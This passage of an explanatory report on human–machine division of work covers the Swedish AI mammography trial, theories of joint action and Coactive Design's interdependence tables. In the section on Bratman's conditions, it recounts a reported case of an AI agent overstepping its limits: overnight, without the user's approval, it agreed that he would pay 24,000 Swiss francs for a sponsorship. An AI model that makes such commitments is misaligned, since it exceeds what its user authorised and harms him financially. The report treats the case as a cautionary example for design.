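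| Decide whether to recall the woman for more tests | Radiologists | Instructed to recall the riskiest 1%, except for obvious false alarms |

We can predict the reduction in readings from the list. The AI's settings were meant to give each score to about a tenth of the scans. If 90 scans in 100 get one reading and 10 get two, the total is 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report a cut of 44.2%, from 109,692 readings to 61,248.

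The close match is partly luck. Only 7.2% of the scans scored 10, and another 0.7% had no score, so 100 scans needed about 108 ordinary readings. That alone would be a cut of 46%. But the trial also counted readings at consensus meetings, and the AI did not reduce the number of meetings. At two readings per meeting, they add almost 8 readings per 100 scans in the AI group and just over 7 in the other. The totals are roughly 115.5 and 207.4 readings per 100 scans, a cut of 44%. A designer who left consensus meetings off the list would have slightly overestimated the savings.

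Nobody timed the readings, so the trial doesn't show how many hours the radiologists saved. Lång and colleagues estimated the time saved for the first 80,000 women at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming radiologists read 50 scans an hour in both groups.

Using AI did not make screening worse. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one was due. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

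Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. But the rates of interval cancer, 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, correspond to about 82 and 93 cases, a difference of 11 that could be due to chance. So most of the 76 extra cancers probably would not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, though some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer, which is reassuring on that point.

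No single level on the 1978 scale describes this whole system. The routing is at about level 7, because the software acts without asking and shows the radiologist the score. The recall decision is at level 4 at most, because the software can flag a scan but only a radiologist can recall a woman. When the software fails to produce a score, the work is back at level 1.

Most people who had to pick one number would probably pick 4, because recall matters most to the patient. A single 4 would hide that, for about 92% of the women in the AI group, software determined that no second radiologist would look unless the first asked for a consensus meeting. The four-stage model of 2000 could represent the system better, but only if the analyst profiled routing and recall separately, which is already a task-based description.

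The task list also helps compare alternatives. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and scans with a high AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found anything. Radiologists still made the final decision, so this too might count as level 4. But it saves no ordinary readings, while the arrangement in the Swedish trial saves nearly half. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation of another arrangement, in which AI replaced the second reader and cut reading time by 32%.

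The trial compared whole procedures, so it can't show which assignment improved detection. The marks, the scores or both may have helped. To find out, researchers would need more groups in which radiologists saw only the marks or only the scores.

### Limits of dividing work into tasks

"Read the scan" is on the radiologist's list in both groups, but the task is different in the AI group because the radiologist knows the risk score before starting. Lång and colleagues intended the score to influence the reading, and expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. A designer who treated the reading as unchanged would be accepting a version of the substitution myth.

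Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group had 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7, and these contained only six cancers, or about one in 5,000 scans. Most of the trial's radiologists read at least 5,000 scans a year, so one who read only low-risk scans might see a single cancer a year. Bainbridge thought people could not keep up this kind of watching. The trial's results show no sign that this did harm, but Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI over time.

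Instructions can also be a poor guide to what people do. The radiologists were supposed to recall the women with the very highest scores, except for obvious false alarms, but Hernström and colleagues report that they recalled only 38.9% of these women. The radiologists evidently used their own judgement, and an analyst who relied on the protocol to describe the division of work would have underestimated how much.

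Some methods include more of these connections. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science of sociotechnical systems and safety* describes EAST, which combines hierarchical task analysis with analyses of coordination and communication. Interdependence analysis also starts from a list of tasks and adds how the participants rely on each other.

*Function allocation in complex systems* objects more broadly that decisions about separate tasks are too narrow a basis for designing an organisation. In the trial, for example, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. Training new radiologists is not one of the listed tasks, but if a clinic adopted the same rule permanently, newcomers could read only the 8% or so of scans that went to two readers, and the clinic would have to find another way for them to gain experience.

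The percentage of tasks an AI does also depends on how finely an analyst divides the work. Suppose one analyst divides screening into five tasks: score, route, mark, read and decide. The AI does three of them, or 60%. Another analyst splits "read" into checking the image quality, reading without the marks, reviewing the marks and comparing the result with a colleague's. The AI now does three of eight tasks, or 38%, although nothing in the clinic has changed. A percentage of tasks is therefore a poor measure of how much control people keep, unless everyone divides the work in the same way. Annett and Duncan's stopping rule gives a reason for choosing one task size over another, but two analysts may still estimate the risks differently.

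This analysis takes time. Naikar and Elix allow a shorter version that analyses only the work domain, and Kovesdi's framework reserves detailed study for the tasks with the greatest safety or economic risk. New sets of levels may also take too long to develop, as Kaber notes in a review, but an engineer can assign a level from an existing scale in minutes.

Speed matters more when the AI system keeps changing. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that a newer version of an AI system gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected by screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. After an update like that, a clinic could keep the same task list and routing rule, but a different set of women would get a second reader. The clinic would have to recheck the routing, though not repeat the whole analysis, and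 the task list would at least make it clear which step to check.

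## What does it mean for a person and a machine to act jointly?

Reading a scan became a different task once the Swedish radiologists could see the AI's risk score. In *Using language*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (1996) argues that doing something alone differs from doing what looks like the same thing as part of a joint action, which several people carry out in coordination.

Clark's example is a Mozart duet. Suppose he plays his part on an electronic keyboard, once alone and once with his friend Michael playing the other part. Someone who heard only Clark's part through earphones might not notice a difference. But when Clark plays alone, he decides when to begin, how fast to go and when to slow down, while in the duet he and Michael have to decide these things together. Clark calls the solo an autonomous action and his part in the duet a participatory action, meaning one that a person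 performs only as part of a joint action.

The participants in a joint action can do very different things. When a shop assistant slips a shoe onto a customer's foot, the customer holds the foot out, and each adjusts to the other. A task list would record both jobs but probably not these adjustments.

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extended Clark's ideas from conversation to relay races, road traffic and football coaching. It set two criteria for joint activity: the parties intend to work together, and what each does depends significantly on what the other does. Two researchers who each write half a paper and combine the halves at the end have worked in parallel but not jointly. A designer who gives half the tasks to a machine may unintentionally set up the person and the machine to work in parallel too.

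### Common ground

People can coordinate because of their common ground, which Clark defines as the knowledge, beliefs and suppositions they believe they share. Suppose Alan points at the pavement and asks Barbara whether she saw his dog run by. To answer, she needs to know English, see where he is pointing and know which dog is his.

Klein and colleagues divide common ground into what the parties bring with them, what has happened in the activity so far, and the activity's current state. What the parties bring includes knowledge of each other's training and habits. People have to keep testing, updating and repairing the common ground they think they share.

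People with enough common ground can coordinate in very few words. Klein and colleagues describe an operation during which a patient's heart rate fell while the senior anaesthetist was out of the room. The junior anaesthetist treated the problem, and the heart rate overshot. The senior anaesthetist looked at the monitors as he returned and remarked, "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the heart was beating fast. The junior replied that this was better than "nice and bradycardic", or slow. The senior anaesthetist now knew there had been an earlier problem, which he could not have learned from the current reading alone.

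Coordination also depends on what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to support the joint work and warn the others before dropping out. In one of their examples, Bob plans to follow Alice's car home from a party because he doesn't know the way. If a friend makes the arrangement for them, Bob may not be sure Alice has agreed to it. When she turns down several side streets, the convoy can fail even though both are competent drivers, because he may think she is lost and leave while she circles back to look for him.

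### Bratman's conditions

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of what makes people's actions cooperative in 1992. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, summarises its three main features:

- mutual responsiveness: each participant adjusts to what the other does and intends;
- commitment to the joint activity: each intends that they do it together;
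- commitment to mutual support: each is prepared to help the other, at least in some circumstances.

The participants' individual plans must also fit together, and both must know that all this is so.

Bratman (2022) develops the account in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* using the example of two people who travel to Boston. Each intends that they go together and that the other's intention help bring this about, which rules out locking the other person in the boot of the car. Each will normally keep to the plan if and only if the other does. They can have different reasons for going.

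Hoffman doubted that anyone can intend another person's actions. Bratman answers that I can intend that we go if I can rely on you to continue as long as I do, because I then have enough influence over whether we go.

For Bratman, acting jointly takes more than responsiveness. Strangers who walk side by side on a crowded pavement constantly respond to each other to avoid colliding, but they aren't walking together, and their plans give them no reason to help each other when something goes wrong. If I intend that we both reach Boston and you can't manage your luggage, my own plan gives me a reason to help you.

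### Which conditions can a machine meet?

Responsiveness is the easiest condition for machines to meet, at least in their behaviour. The undersea arm could slow down when its operator hesitates, and an AI agent can change its approach when a user corrects it.

Engineers can imitate commitment by programming a machine to keep working towards a goal and report when it can't continue. But Bratman's travellers also stop when the other person gives up the plan. A machine that carries on after its user has given up the plan doesn't meet this part of the condition.

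People and machines that act jointly have to support each other. A machine can help with a task outside its usual role, but according to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), people may see machines as having a weaker claim to reciprocal treatment, even when the machines cooperate. The paper also cites 2025 experiments by Makovi and colleagues in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they took to be machines. An operator doesn't owe the undersea arm kindness, but the work suffers if she changes the plan without telling it.

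Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, assesses AI agents against Bratman's conditions for shared activity and concludes that the agents create a "functional illusion" of it. They divide a goal into steps, respond to feedback and keep track of earlier exchanges, so users treat them as competent partners and check them less. But in Yao's view, the agents don't form shared intentions and can't take part in genuine common knowledge.

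In one of Yao's cases, which the New York Times reported in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent was responsive and persistent, but its plan did not fit what he could afford.

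Bratman's account doesn't settle whether joint action requires intentions. He claims only that his conditions are sufficient, and he allows that other psychological mechanisms could play the same role. His account therefore doesn't rule out joint action between a person and a machine without intentions, but because it describes how human minds support cooperation, it doesn't establish that such action is possible either.

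Many engineers define joint activity more loosely. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) follows Clark in defining it by how each party's actions depend on the other's. That definition arguably includes the strangers on the pavement. Klein and colleagues also count drivers on a highway, though each may want only to get home safely.

Intentions keep human partners working on a shared plan, lead them to help when it runs into trouble, and give them a reason to tell each other before they quit. For design, these functions matter more than whether a machine has a mind, and researchers can test whether a machine performs them without settling that question. In *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, Cila uses Bratman's framework in this practical way to identify qualities that designers should aim for.

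### The ten challenges

*Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) gives the best-known list of what joint activity requires of a machine. The challenges, numbered as in the paper, fall into four groups.

| What the machine has to do | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Commit to the shared work | Enter into a Basic Compact (1), negotiate goals (7), help keep down the cost of coordination (10) |
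| Let people follow what it is doing | Be predictable (3), make its status and intentions obvious (5) |
| Follow what people are doing | Model their intentions and actions (2), interpret their signals (6), help manage attention (9) |
| Let people influence it | Be directable (4), plan collaboratively (8) |

For a machine, commitment includes accepting the joint goal and warning people when it can't do its part. The goal may also have to change. Traditional planning software takes in a set of goals and produces a plan as if the plan covered every situation, so it is little help when people need to reconsider what they want. Coordination also takes time and effort, and a machine that constantly reports and asks for confirmation can create more work than it saves.

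A machine has to show its current state and what it will do next so that people can follow it. Airline pilots have sometimes not understood what their flight management systems were doing or why. Klein, Woods and colleagues therefore reject the advice that good automation should be barely noticeable. They also point out that the more a system adapts to an operator's style, the less predictable it may become, and the harder it may be for the operator to adapt to it.

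Keeping track of people is probably the hardest part of acting jointly. During an army exercise that Klein, Woods and colleagues observed, news of a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether a member of his staff had noticed it, so he called to check. A machine that only puts a warning on a screen leaves the same uncertainty about whether anyone has noticed it.

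Timing is another difficulty. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot may compensate without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew then takes over late and unprepared. An alarm at a fixed threshold only partly solves this, because it will often sound too early or too late. A human copilot would probably mention that the aircraft was getting harder to hold level, and would choose a moment when the captain could listen.

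Klein, Woods and colleagues suggest that people influence a machine through policies, which are explicit limits on its behaviour that people can change while it is running. A rule against spending more than 100 francs without approval would have stopped the Davos sponsorship, provided the software enforced it. Collaborative planning is more demanding because the person and the machine have to treat the whole plan as provisional and revise it together.

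The ten challenges are an argument based on earlier research and field observations, so they don't show how much performance improves when a machine meets them. Klein, Woods and colleagues thought no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into a Basic Compact, and that future machines might be teammates only in the way a young child or a novice can be. They expected such machines to interpret language too literally and miss nuance. AI agents in 2026 are much better with language, though this improvement didn't help Heyneman.

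### Sharing the lead and asking questions

Two earlier approaches moved away from assigning each task to one party in advance. In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the machine can take the lead, and each contributes what it does best at the time. James Allen, a computer scientist who helped develop the idea, also worked with George Ferguson on software that monitors a team's plan, looks for likely failures and starts replanning when circumstances change.

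Johnson and colleagues credit mixed initiative with treating the division of work as a continuing give and take that the designer doesn't fix beforehand. But they complain that in practice researchers still concentrate on who gets which task and who has the authority to act. Allen even proposed levels of mixed-initiative interaction. Passing tasks back and forth more smoothly doesn't ensure that the person and the machine help each other while both are working.

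The roboticist Terrence Fong's collaborative control, from 2001, comes closer to Clark's duet. The robot can ask the person questions while it works, and if the person doesn't answer, it decides for itself. Johnson and colleagues' *Coactive Design* credits Fong with introducing to robotics the idea that both parties can take part in the same action at once.

For example, the undersea arm might find something wrapped around the valve handle and ask the operator whether it is rope or weed. If she recognises it, she can improve the arm's next movement by answering, without taking over. If she is busy, the arm has to choose without her answer, perhaps by treating the object as rope and clearing it first.

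At level 6 on the 1978 scale, the computer treats silence as consent to its plan. Under collaborative control, the robot asks for information it lacks, and it still lacks that information if nobody answers. Designers therefore have to decide what the robot should do when each kind of question goes unanswered. If Heyneman's agent had asked him about the sponsorship, he would have been asleep and not replied. A sensible default would have let the agent keep sending emails but not commit any money.

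### Teammates or tools?

Some researchers are uneasy with talk of compacts and commitment between people and machines. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that calling machines teammates misleads users and designers. He quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who concluded that "robots fail as teammates" because people expect them to fill a human role and react badly when they can't. He also cites Lionel Robert's warning that humanlike robots can lead people to become emotionally attached, misuse the robots and expect them to take responsibility.

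Shneiderman holds that only people and organisations can be responsible, so a machine's name should make clear who is in control. He approves of the US Air Force's change from "unmanned autonomous vehicles" to "remotely piloted vehicles". He also thinks that imitating people wastes what computers do best. For example, one team designed a rescue robot to describe its camera images to the operator in text messages, although a photo or video would have been faster and more informative. Shneiderman prefers the terms "supertools" and "tele-bots" for machines such as the da Vinci surgical robot, whose instruments a surgeon guides from a console.

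Part of this argument concerns humanlike design, which engineers can avoid whatever they call the machine. The part about expectations is harder to dismiss, and the ten challenges partly support it. Klein, Woods and colleagues warn that people often predict a teammate's thinking from their own, which doesn't usually work with machines. Calling a machine a "teammate" may encourage this mistake.

Supporters of the term reply that a teammate need not have human abilities. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post to a human-factors discussion group, recounts that they often give the example of search-and-rescue teams that pair people with dogs. According to the review *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), critics of the tool view also argue that its usual examples leave out the complex, parallel work that the teammate metaphor is meant for. A surgeon who guides a robot's every movement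 doesn't need to negotiate goals with it, but someone who leaves an agent working overnight needs it to respond sensibly when circumstances change.

Designers have to plan how a person and a machine will coordinate, whether they call the machine a tool or a teammate. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog helps with navigation but creates a new need, because the person must be able to control where it leads. Johnson and colleagues admit that words such as "teamwork" are too abstract for an engineer to build from, so they turn them into requirements for what each party can observe, predict and direct.

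Shneiderman and the teamwork researchers agree on a good deal, since both want machines to be predictable and controllable. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) treats his approach as compatible with teammate metaphors, provided people keep the final authority. He and the teamwork researchers differ most over whether a machine should also take the initiative, negotiate goals and build a model of the person. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the debate over names "quite sterile" and propose a third name, "sidekick", which seems unlikely to help much.

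### Working with AI agents over time

Recent work on AI agents focuses on maintaining common ground over days or weeks. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues argue in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (2026) that access to the same files isn't enough to maintain it. Suppose a scientific team changes its hypothesis but leaves the old one in a project file. An agent that relies on the file may write flawless code to test the old hypothesis.

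Lindley and colleagues cite Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), who found that giving agents files of background information raised costs and did not generally improve their success. They also cite Shaikh and colleagues (2024), who found that language models did less than people to establish common ground and seemed to respond as if it already existed. The 2024 result may not hold for current models, although a model that writes more fluently doesn't necessarily check more often that it has understood.

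Lindley and colleagues say an agent "understands" something only in the sense that it keeps a usable representation and acts compatibly with the team. This definition avoids the dispute about machine minds but still sets a standard an agent can fail. They propose that teams rebuild their shared understanding when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. They base this proposal on two studies of teams and on their own experience, and have not yet tested it.

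Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, are less confident that regular updates will keep people and agents aligned. They identify uncertainty about what an agent will do during a task, whether its outputs are well founded, and whether it will behave the same way next time. These uncertainties threaten all three parts of common ground. People may not know the current state of the work, may have a false record of what has happened, and may rely on outdated knowledge of the agent's habits.

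Members of human teams usually understand each other better as they work together. Lou and colleagues warn that with agents, repeated updates could make misunderstandings worse, and that people could feel well informed while losing real oversight. This is a theoretical argument and a research agenda, not an experimental finding. But a user's knowledge of an agent can easily become outdated. A developer can change the agent's model, memory or tools overnight, and a user who has spent months learning when to trust it may not notice. Developers could at least tell users about such changes and how the agent is likely to behave differently.

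## How are observability, predictability and directability turned into design requirements?

When a developer changes an agent's model, telling users helps them predict what the agent will do. Designers could support joint work in many such ways, but no project has time for all of them. Coactive Design, a method that Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, helps a designer work out which ones a particular job needs. The designer lists what the job requires, rates who could do each part and who could help, and chooses which kinds of help to support. Finally, before building anything, the designer writes down what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct for that help to work.

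### Required and opportunistic interdependence

In this method, capacity is everything a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches a can of soda. It has to know where the refrigerator is, plan a route, open the door and pick up the can. It also needs enough battery charge, and if somebody wants the soda within thirty seconds, it has to be fast enough.

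A robot that lacks any of these is dependent in that situation. A robot that is independent with a full battery may become dependent when the battery is nearly flat, so a designer has to judge dependence for each activity and the conditions in which it takes place.

Interdependence is the set of relationships that the parties use to manage dependencies in their joint work. Some of these are required, or "hard". For example, a robot that can lift only 50 pounds can't move a heavier box unless someone takes part of the weight. Others are opportunistic, or "soft", meaning that the work could go ahead without them but goes better with them, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain or that she is running late. Johnson and colleagues say that, in their experience, good teams often differ from great ones in how well they manage soft interdependence. This gives designers a reason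 to look beyond what the machine can't do, because soft relationships don't come from a missing capacity.

Each relationship has a reason and a remedy, and the remedy can create a new dependency. The guide dog, for instance, creates a need for the person to control where it leads. Commands can meet this need, but the dog has to learn them. A designer therefore can't list every dependency at the start and has to look for new ones after adding each remedy.

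Each relationship also depends on both parties. Johnson and colleagues compare it to the coupling between a railway engine and a cargo car, which works only if the two halves fit and both can bear the load. If a robot sends a warning but the operator's screen doesn't display it, only one half of the coupling is in place.

### The three aims in both directions

Observability, predictability and directability therefore apply to the person as well as the machine. For the undersea arm and its operator, the design requirements might include the following.

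| Aim | What the operator needs from the arm | What the arm needs from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Its position, its camera images and how sure it is that it has found the right valve | Signs of whether she has seen its message or is busy with another vehicle |
| Predictability | What it will do next, and when it will ask for help | How soon she is likely to answer, and whether she is about to take the controls |
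| Directability | Ways to stop it, correct it or suggest another approach | Ways to get her attention, warn her or ask her to check something |

Observability includes being able to interpret what one sees, so raw sensor readings may not be enough. Predictability covers acting as others expect and letting them work out what one is trying to do. Directability ranges from explicit commands to hints. For example, a robotic arm is directing its operator if it reports falling battery power so that she will change her plan.

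The right-hand column is easier to overlook. In Fong's collaborative control, the person makes up for gaps in the robot's perception and reasoning. Johnson and colleagues extend this so that the person and the machine can each help with any part of the other's work, from sensing to acting. They also map most of the ten challenges for team players onto observability, predictability and directability.

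A 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, which Johnson and colleagues cite, shows what can happen when designers neglect these aims. A team of scientists working with a robot in a desert couldn't watch it carry out their commands, which would have helped them work out what had gone wrong. They were also unsure why it made certain decisions, and the robot alone controlled some actions.

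In Coactive Design, the designer aims for enough observability, predictability and directability to support the chosen relationships, rather than as much as possible, because too much information can cause as much trouble as too little. An operator who supervises three undersea arms doesn't want every joint angle from each. If nobody can say which decision a piece of information would support, the designer has a good reason to leave it out.

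In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, Calvert (2026) says his system follows Coactive Design but strives to be "maximally" observable, predictable and directable. Matthew Johnson, who led the 2014 work, was on Calvert's dissertation committee. Calvert may aim for the maximum because his operators write and repair the robot's behaviour while it is running, so almost any detail might be useful to them. People who only supervise a finished robot need less.

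### The interdependence analysis table

The main tool of Coactive Design is the interdependence analysis table. Its first columns contain an ordinary hierarchical task analysis. The next column lists the capacities each subtask requires, such as what a person or machine must sense, know, decide or do.

The designer then lists the possible arrangements of the team. Each arrangement has one performer, who mainly does the work, and one or more supporters. With one person and one robot, there are two arrangements, because either can be the performer. For each capacity, the designer assigns one of four colours to the performer and to every supporter.

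| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Can contribute, but needs help | Must help |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

The colours rank performers from most to least capable, but for supporters they show what kind of help is possible. Orange means the supporter's help is required, and green means it is useful but optional.

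The designer reads the colours in pairs, one for the performer and one for the supporter. *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design* (Zach, 2016), a thesis on planning a team of Marines and robots, gives an example. A robot can search a room for an object but will miss one on a tall table, out of its view. A person who checks the table makes the search more reliable. The robot is yellow as performer and the person is yellow as supporter, so there is an opportunity for soft interdependence.

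If the supporter is red, the performer is a single point of failure, because nobody can help when something goes wrong. This may be acceptable if the performer is green. If the performer is yellow, the design is brittle, and engineers have to make the performer more reliable or find another supporter. If both are orange, each needs the other to do the task. If both are green, the performer can manage alone but might save time with help. For example, a person can plan a route, but a robot may find the shortest one much faster.

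The table shows which relationships are possible and leaves the designer to choose among them. When two arrangements both look useful but neither is fully reliable, it often makes sense to support both, so that the team has another way to do the job if the first one fails. The designer then asks the following about each chosen relationship:

- Who needs to observe what, and from whom?
- Who needs to be able to predict what?
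- How do they need to be able to direct each other?

The answers are the design requirements. The designer then chooses mechanisms to meet them, such as a display or an alarm, and checks whether each mechanism changes anything else in the table.

### A robot that isn't sure it can pass

Johnson and colleagues illustrate these steps with an obstacle from Fong's work. A robot vehicle can steer around obstacles by itself, but it sometimes misjudges whether it could drive through one. Tall grass and a low wall may produce similar sensor readings. A designer might fill in a fuller version of their table like this.

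| Capacity | Robot drives: robot | Robot drives: operator helps | Operator drives: operator | Operator drives: robot helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense the obstacle | Green | Red | Orange | Orange |
| Judge whether it is passable | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Drive past or through it | Green | Red | Orange | Orange |

If the operator drives by remote control, she depends on the robot's cameras and wheels throughout. If the robot drives, she can help only to judge the obstacle, and the robot can do the rest alone. The designer lets the robot drive and supports her help with the middle row.

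This choice creates three requirements. The robot must show the operator the obstacle so that she can judge it (observability), even though the robot needs no help with sensing. She must be able to change what the robot does, because her judgement is useless otherwise (directability). The robot must also ask for help predictably before going ahead, so that she doesn't have to watch it all the time in case it needs her (predictability).

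Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer. When the robot was uncertain about an obstacle, the screen showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question, and the robot acted on the answer. Johnson and colleagues judge this design sufficient, though other designs could have met the same requirements.

The arrangement depends on how well the robot recognises its own uncertainty. Suppose it meets 100 obstacles and would misjudge ten without help. It asks the operator about the 20 it is unsure of, which include seven of those ten. If she answers every question correctly, she prevents seven mistakes. The other three remain because the robot is confident in its wrong judgements and doesn't ask about them. An engineer could make the robot ask more readily. If it asked about 50 obstacles, including nine of the ten, her correct answers would prevent two more mistakes, but she would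 have to answer 30 more questions. At 20 seconds each, that would take another ten minutes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens when the robot hits a wall, so "enough" varies from job to job.

The robot also needs information from the operator. If she hasn't answered, a robot that can detect whether she is still studying the picture or has left her desk could wait in the first case and choose a cautious route in the second. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", an operator who can't make out the picture has to guess, and the robot will act on her guess as if she were sure. Adding a "can't tell" button would be an easy fix.

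The last step is to check how each change affects the rest of the work. Suppose engineers improve the robot until it asks one question a day instead of one every ten minutes. The operator now has time for other work and no longer follows the robot's journey. When a question does arrive, she may need a map and the last minute of video as well as a single picture of a bush. Making the robot more capable has therefore increased what she needs to observe. In slides on the method, Johnson and colleagues argue more generally that more competent machines need more sophisticated skills in collaboration.

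### Planning a robot's footsteps

A designer using the 1978 scale might choose level 5 for a humanoid robot that has to walk across rubble to pick up a hose. Software would plan the footsteps, and the robot would walk once the operator approved. One interface could show each planned footstep on a three-dimensional model of the rubble and let the operator move any of them. Another could display "path ready" above an approval button. Both are level 5, but only the first lets her notice that the robot is about to step on a loose brick and correct that one step.

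An interdependence analysis table would show the difference, because the designer has to list the capacities needed to reach the hose and ask who could help with each. Johnson and colleagues did this for a 2013 competition in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. Their robot couldn't recognise the hose, but its operator easily could, so the operator placed a virtual hose in a model of the scene and the software used its position to plan the robot's footsteps. This saved the team the time needed to develop software for recognising hoses.

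The operator could do little, however, to help the robot balance as it carried out the footsteps, because signals took at least half a second to travel between them. The robot had to balance on its own, so the team put a great deal of work into making its walking software reliable. The team could not have learned from an autonomy level assigned to "walking to the hose" that it should put less effort into recognition and more into balance.

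The best division of work also changed with the terrain. Operators could leave walking largely to the software on flat ground and become more involved on difficult ground, without switching the robot into a different mode. Calvert's system similarly lets an operator either give the robot a destination and have software plan the steps, or place the steps by hand. A designer describing this with autonomy levels would have to assign a new level to each stretch of ground.

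The autonomy level specifies whether the robot may start walking before the operator agrees. The table's colours don't show this, because they rate only what each party is able to do. A designer who used only the colours could produce an excellent display of the planned footsteps but forget to decide what the robot should do if nobody approves them.

### Ratings, size and skill

*Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) tries to fill this gap by adding permission and willingness to the original table. In its example, a person and a robot make fries together. The robot isn't allowed to hold a knife, however well it can chop. The person can peel the potatoes alone but isn't willing to. The original colours wouldn't show either fact because they rate only capacity.

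A more detailed table takes more work to fill in. The first version of Centeio Jorge and colleagues' table had 24 cells for each task, and the four researchers who tried it found this overwhelming. Centeio Jorge and colleagues cut it to nine ratings per task, with the rest following automatically, and tested it with two firefighters and three researchers. The group used it to plan how a firefighter and a robot would search a burning building. They agreed on a final table, and four of the five thought it would help with planning. But this was a single session, and it didn't test whether the table led to a better team.

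The group also had trouble deciding who was doing what. One participant thought that a firefighter driving the robot by remote control was performing the task jointly with it, while another thought this sounded more like human support. The obstacle table above has the same problem, since a second designer might not agree that an operator at the controls is "orange". Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest dividing the task further, into deciding on the next movement and physically making it. This should settle many of the disagreements, although each division adds rows to the table.

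The table also grows quickly with the size of the team. If each member takes a turn as performer while the others support, a team of two needs four ratings per capacity, a team of three needs nine and a team of five needs 25. The team in Zach's analysis had a Marine, an aircraft and a ground vehicle, so a job with 200 capacities would need 1,800 ratings. Zach marked roles that don't apply in grey. For example, only the aircraft could resolve airspace, and the ground vehicle could not help, so seven of the nine cells were grey. Even so, the tables were so large that Zach had to split them into sections to discuss them.

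People assign each colour by judgement, because no rule states how reliable a performer must be to move from yellow to green. Yellow could stand for a robot that is right 99% of the time or one that is right only 60% of the time. In *Coactive Design in Systems Engineering*, a thesis on search and rescue, Tai (2021) suggests that researchers look for categories that don't depend on colour and include a specification for each capacity. A specification like "judges 95% of obstacles correctly in daylight" would give engineers something to test, and labels in words would help colour-blind readers.

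Ratings also go out of date. A remote operator can't recognise anything until engineers have built a video link, so her rating changes as the design progresses, and it may change again after dark. Johnson and colleagues have since developed joint activity graphs, which model the structure, process and possible interactions of a shared task. Each machine in a team can run the same graph and update it with its own information, which isn't possible with a table drawn up in advance.

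The colours do not show how much time and attention help takes. An operator who could improve the robot's judgement is marked yellow whether the robot interrupts her twice a day or twice a minute. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly address the burden of coordination, though they expect the table to direct effort to where it will help most. A designer could estimate the number and length of the interruptions separately, as in the obstacle example.

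Choosing a mechanism remains "more of an art than a science", in their words. A designer can use the requirements to reject a display that doesn't show the obstacle, but not to find a better one. It is also useful to check whether a single mechanism can serve several relationships. For instance, an operator can learn from regular progress reports both how the work is going and when it is finished.

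MITRE's *Human Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* starts with interviews in which experts who do the work describe, for example, how they keep track of the big picture and how they improvise. Analysts sort the answers under headings that include observability, predictability and directability, and then write requirements from them. Designers could also use interviews like these to fill in the capacities in an interdependence analysis table, which they might otherwise have to guess.

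Once a prototype exists, its users can judge it. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents questionnaire scales, based on the same theory of joint activity, that measure how well people think a partner can contribute to joint work and how well they think it does in practice. Low scores would suggest that the designer rated something too generously, but high scores are less informative because a user may be happy with a robot that never asks about the obstacles it misjudges.

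## Do people and machines do better when their joint work is designed for?

To find out whether a design helps people get more done, researchers have to measure the work as well as ask users' opinions. Johnson and colleagues, who developed Coactive Design, have done this in a small experiment and in a series of robot competitions. Other researchers have run dozens of studies of people taking advice from AI.

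### More autonomy without coordination

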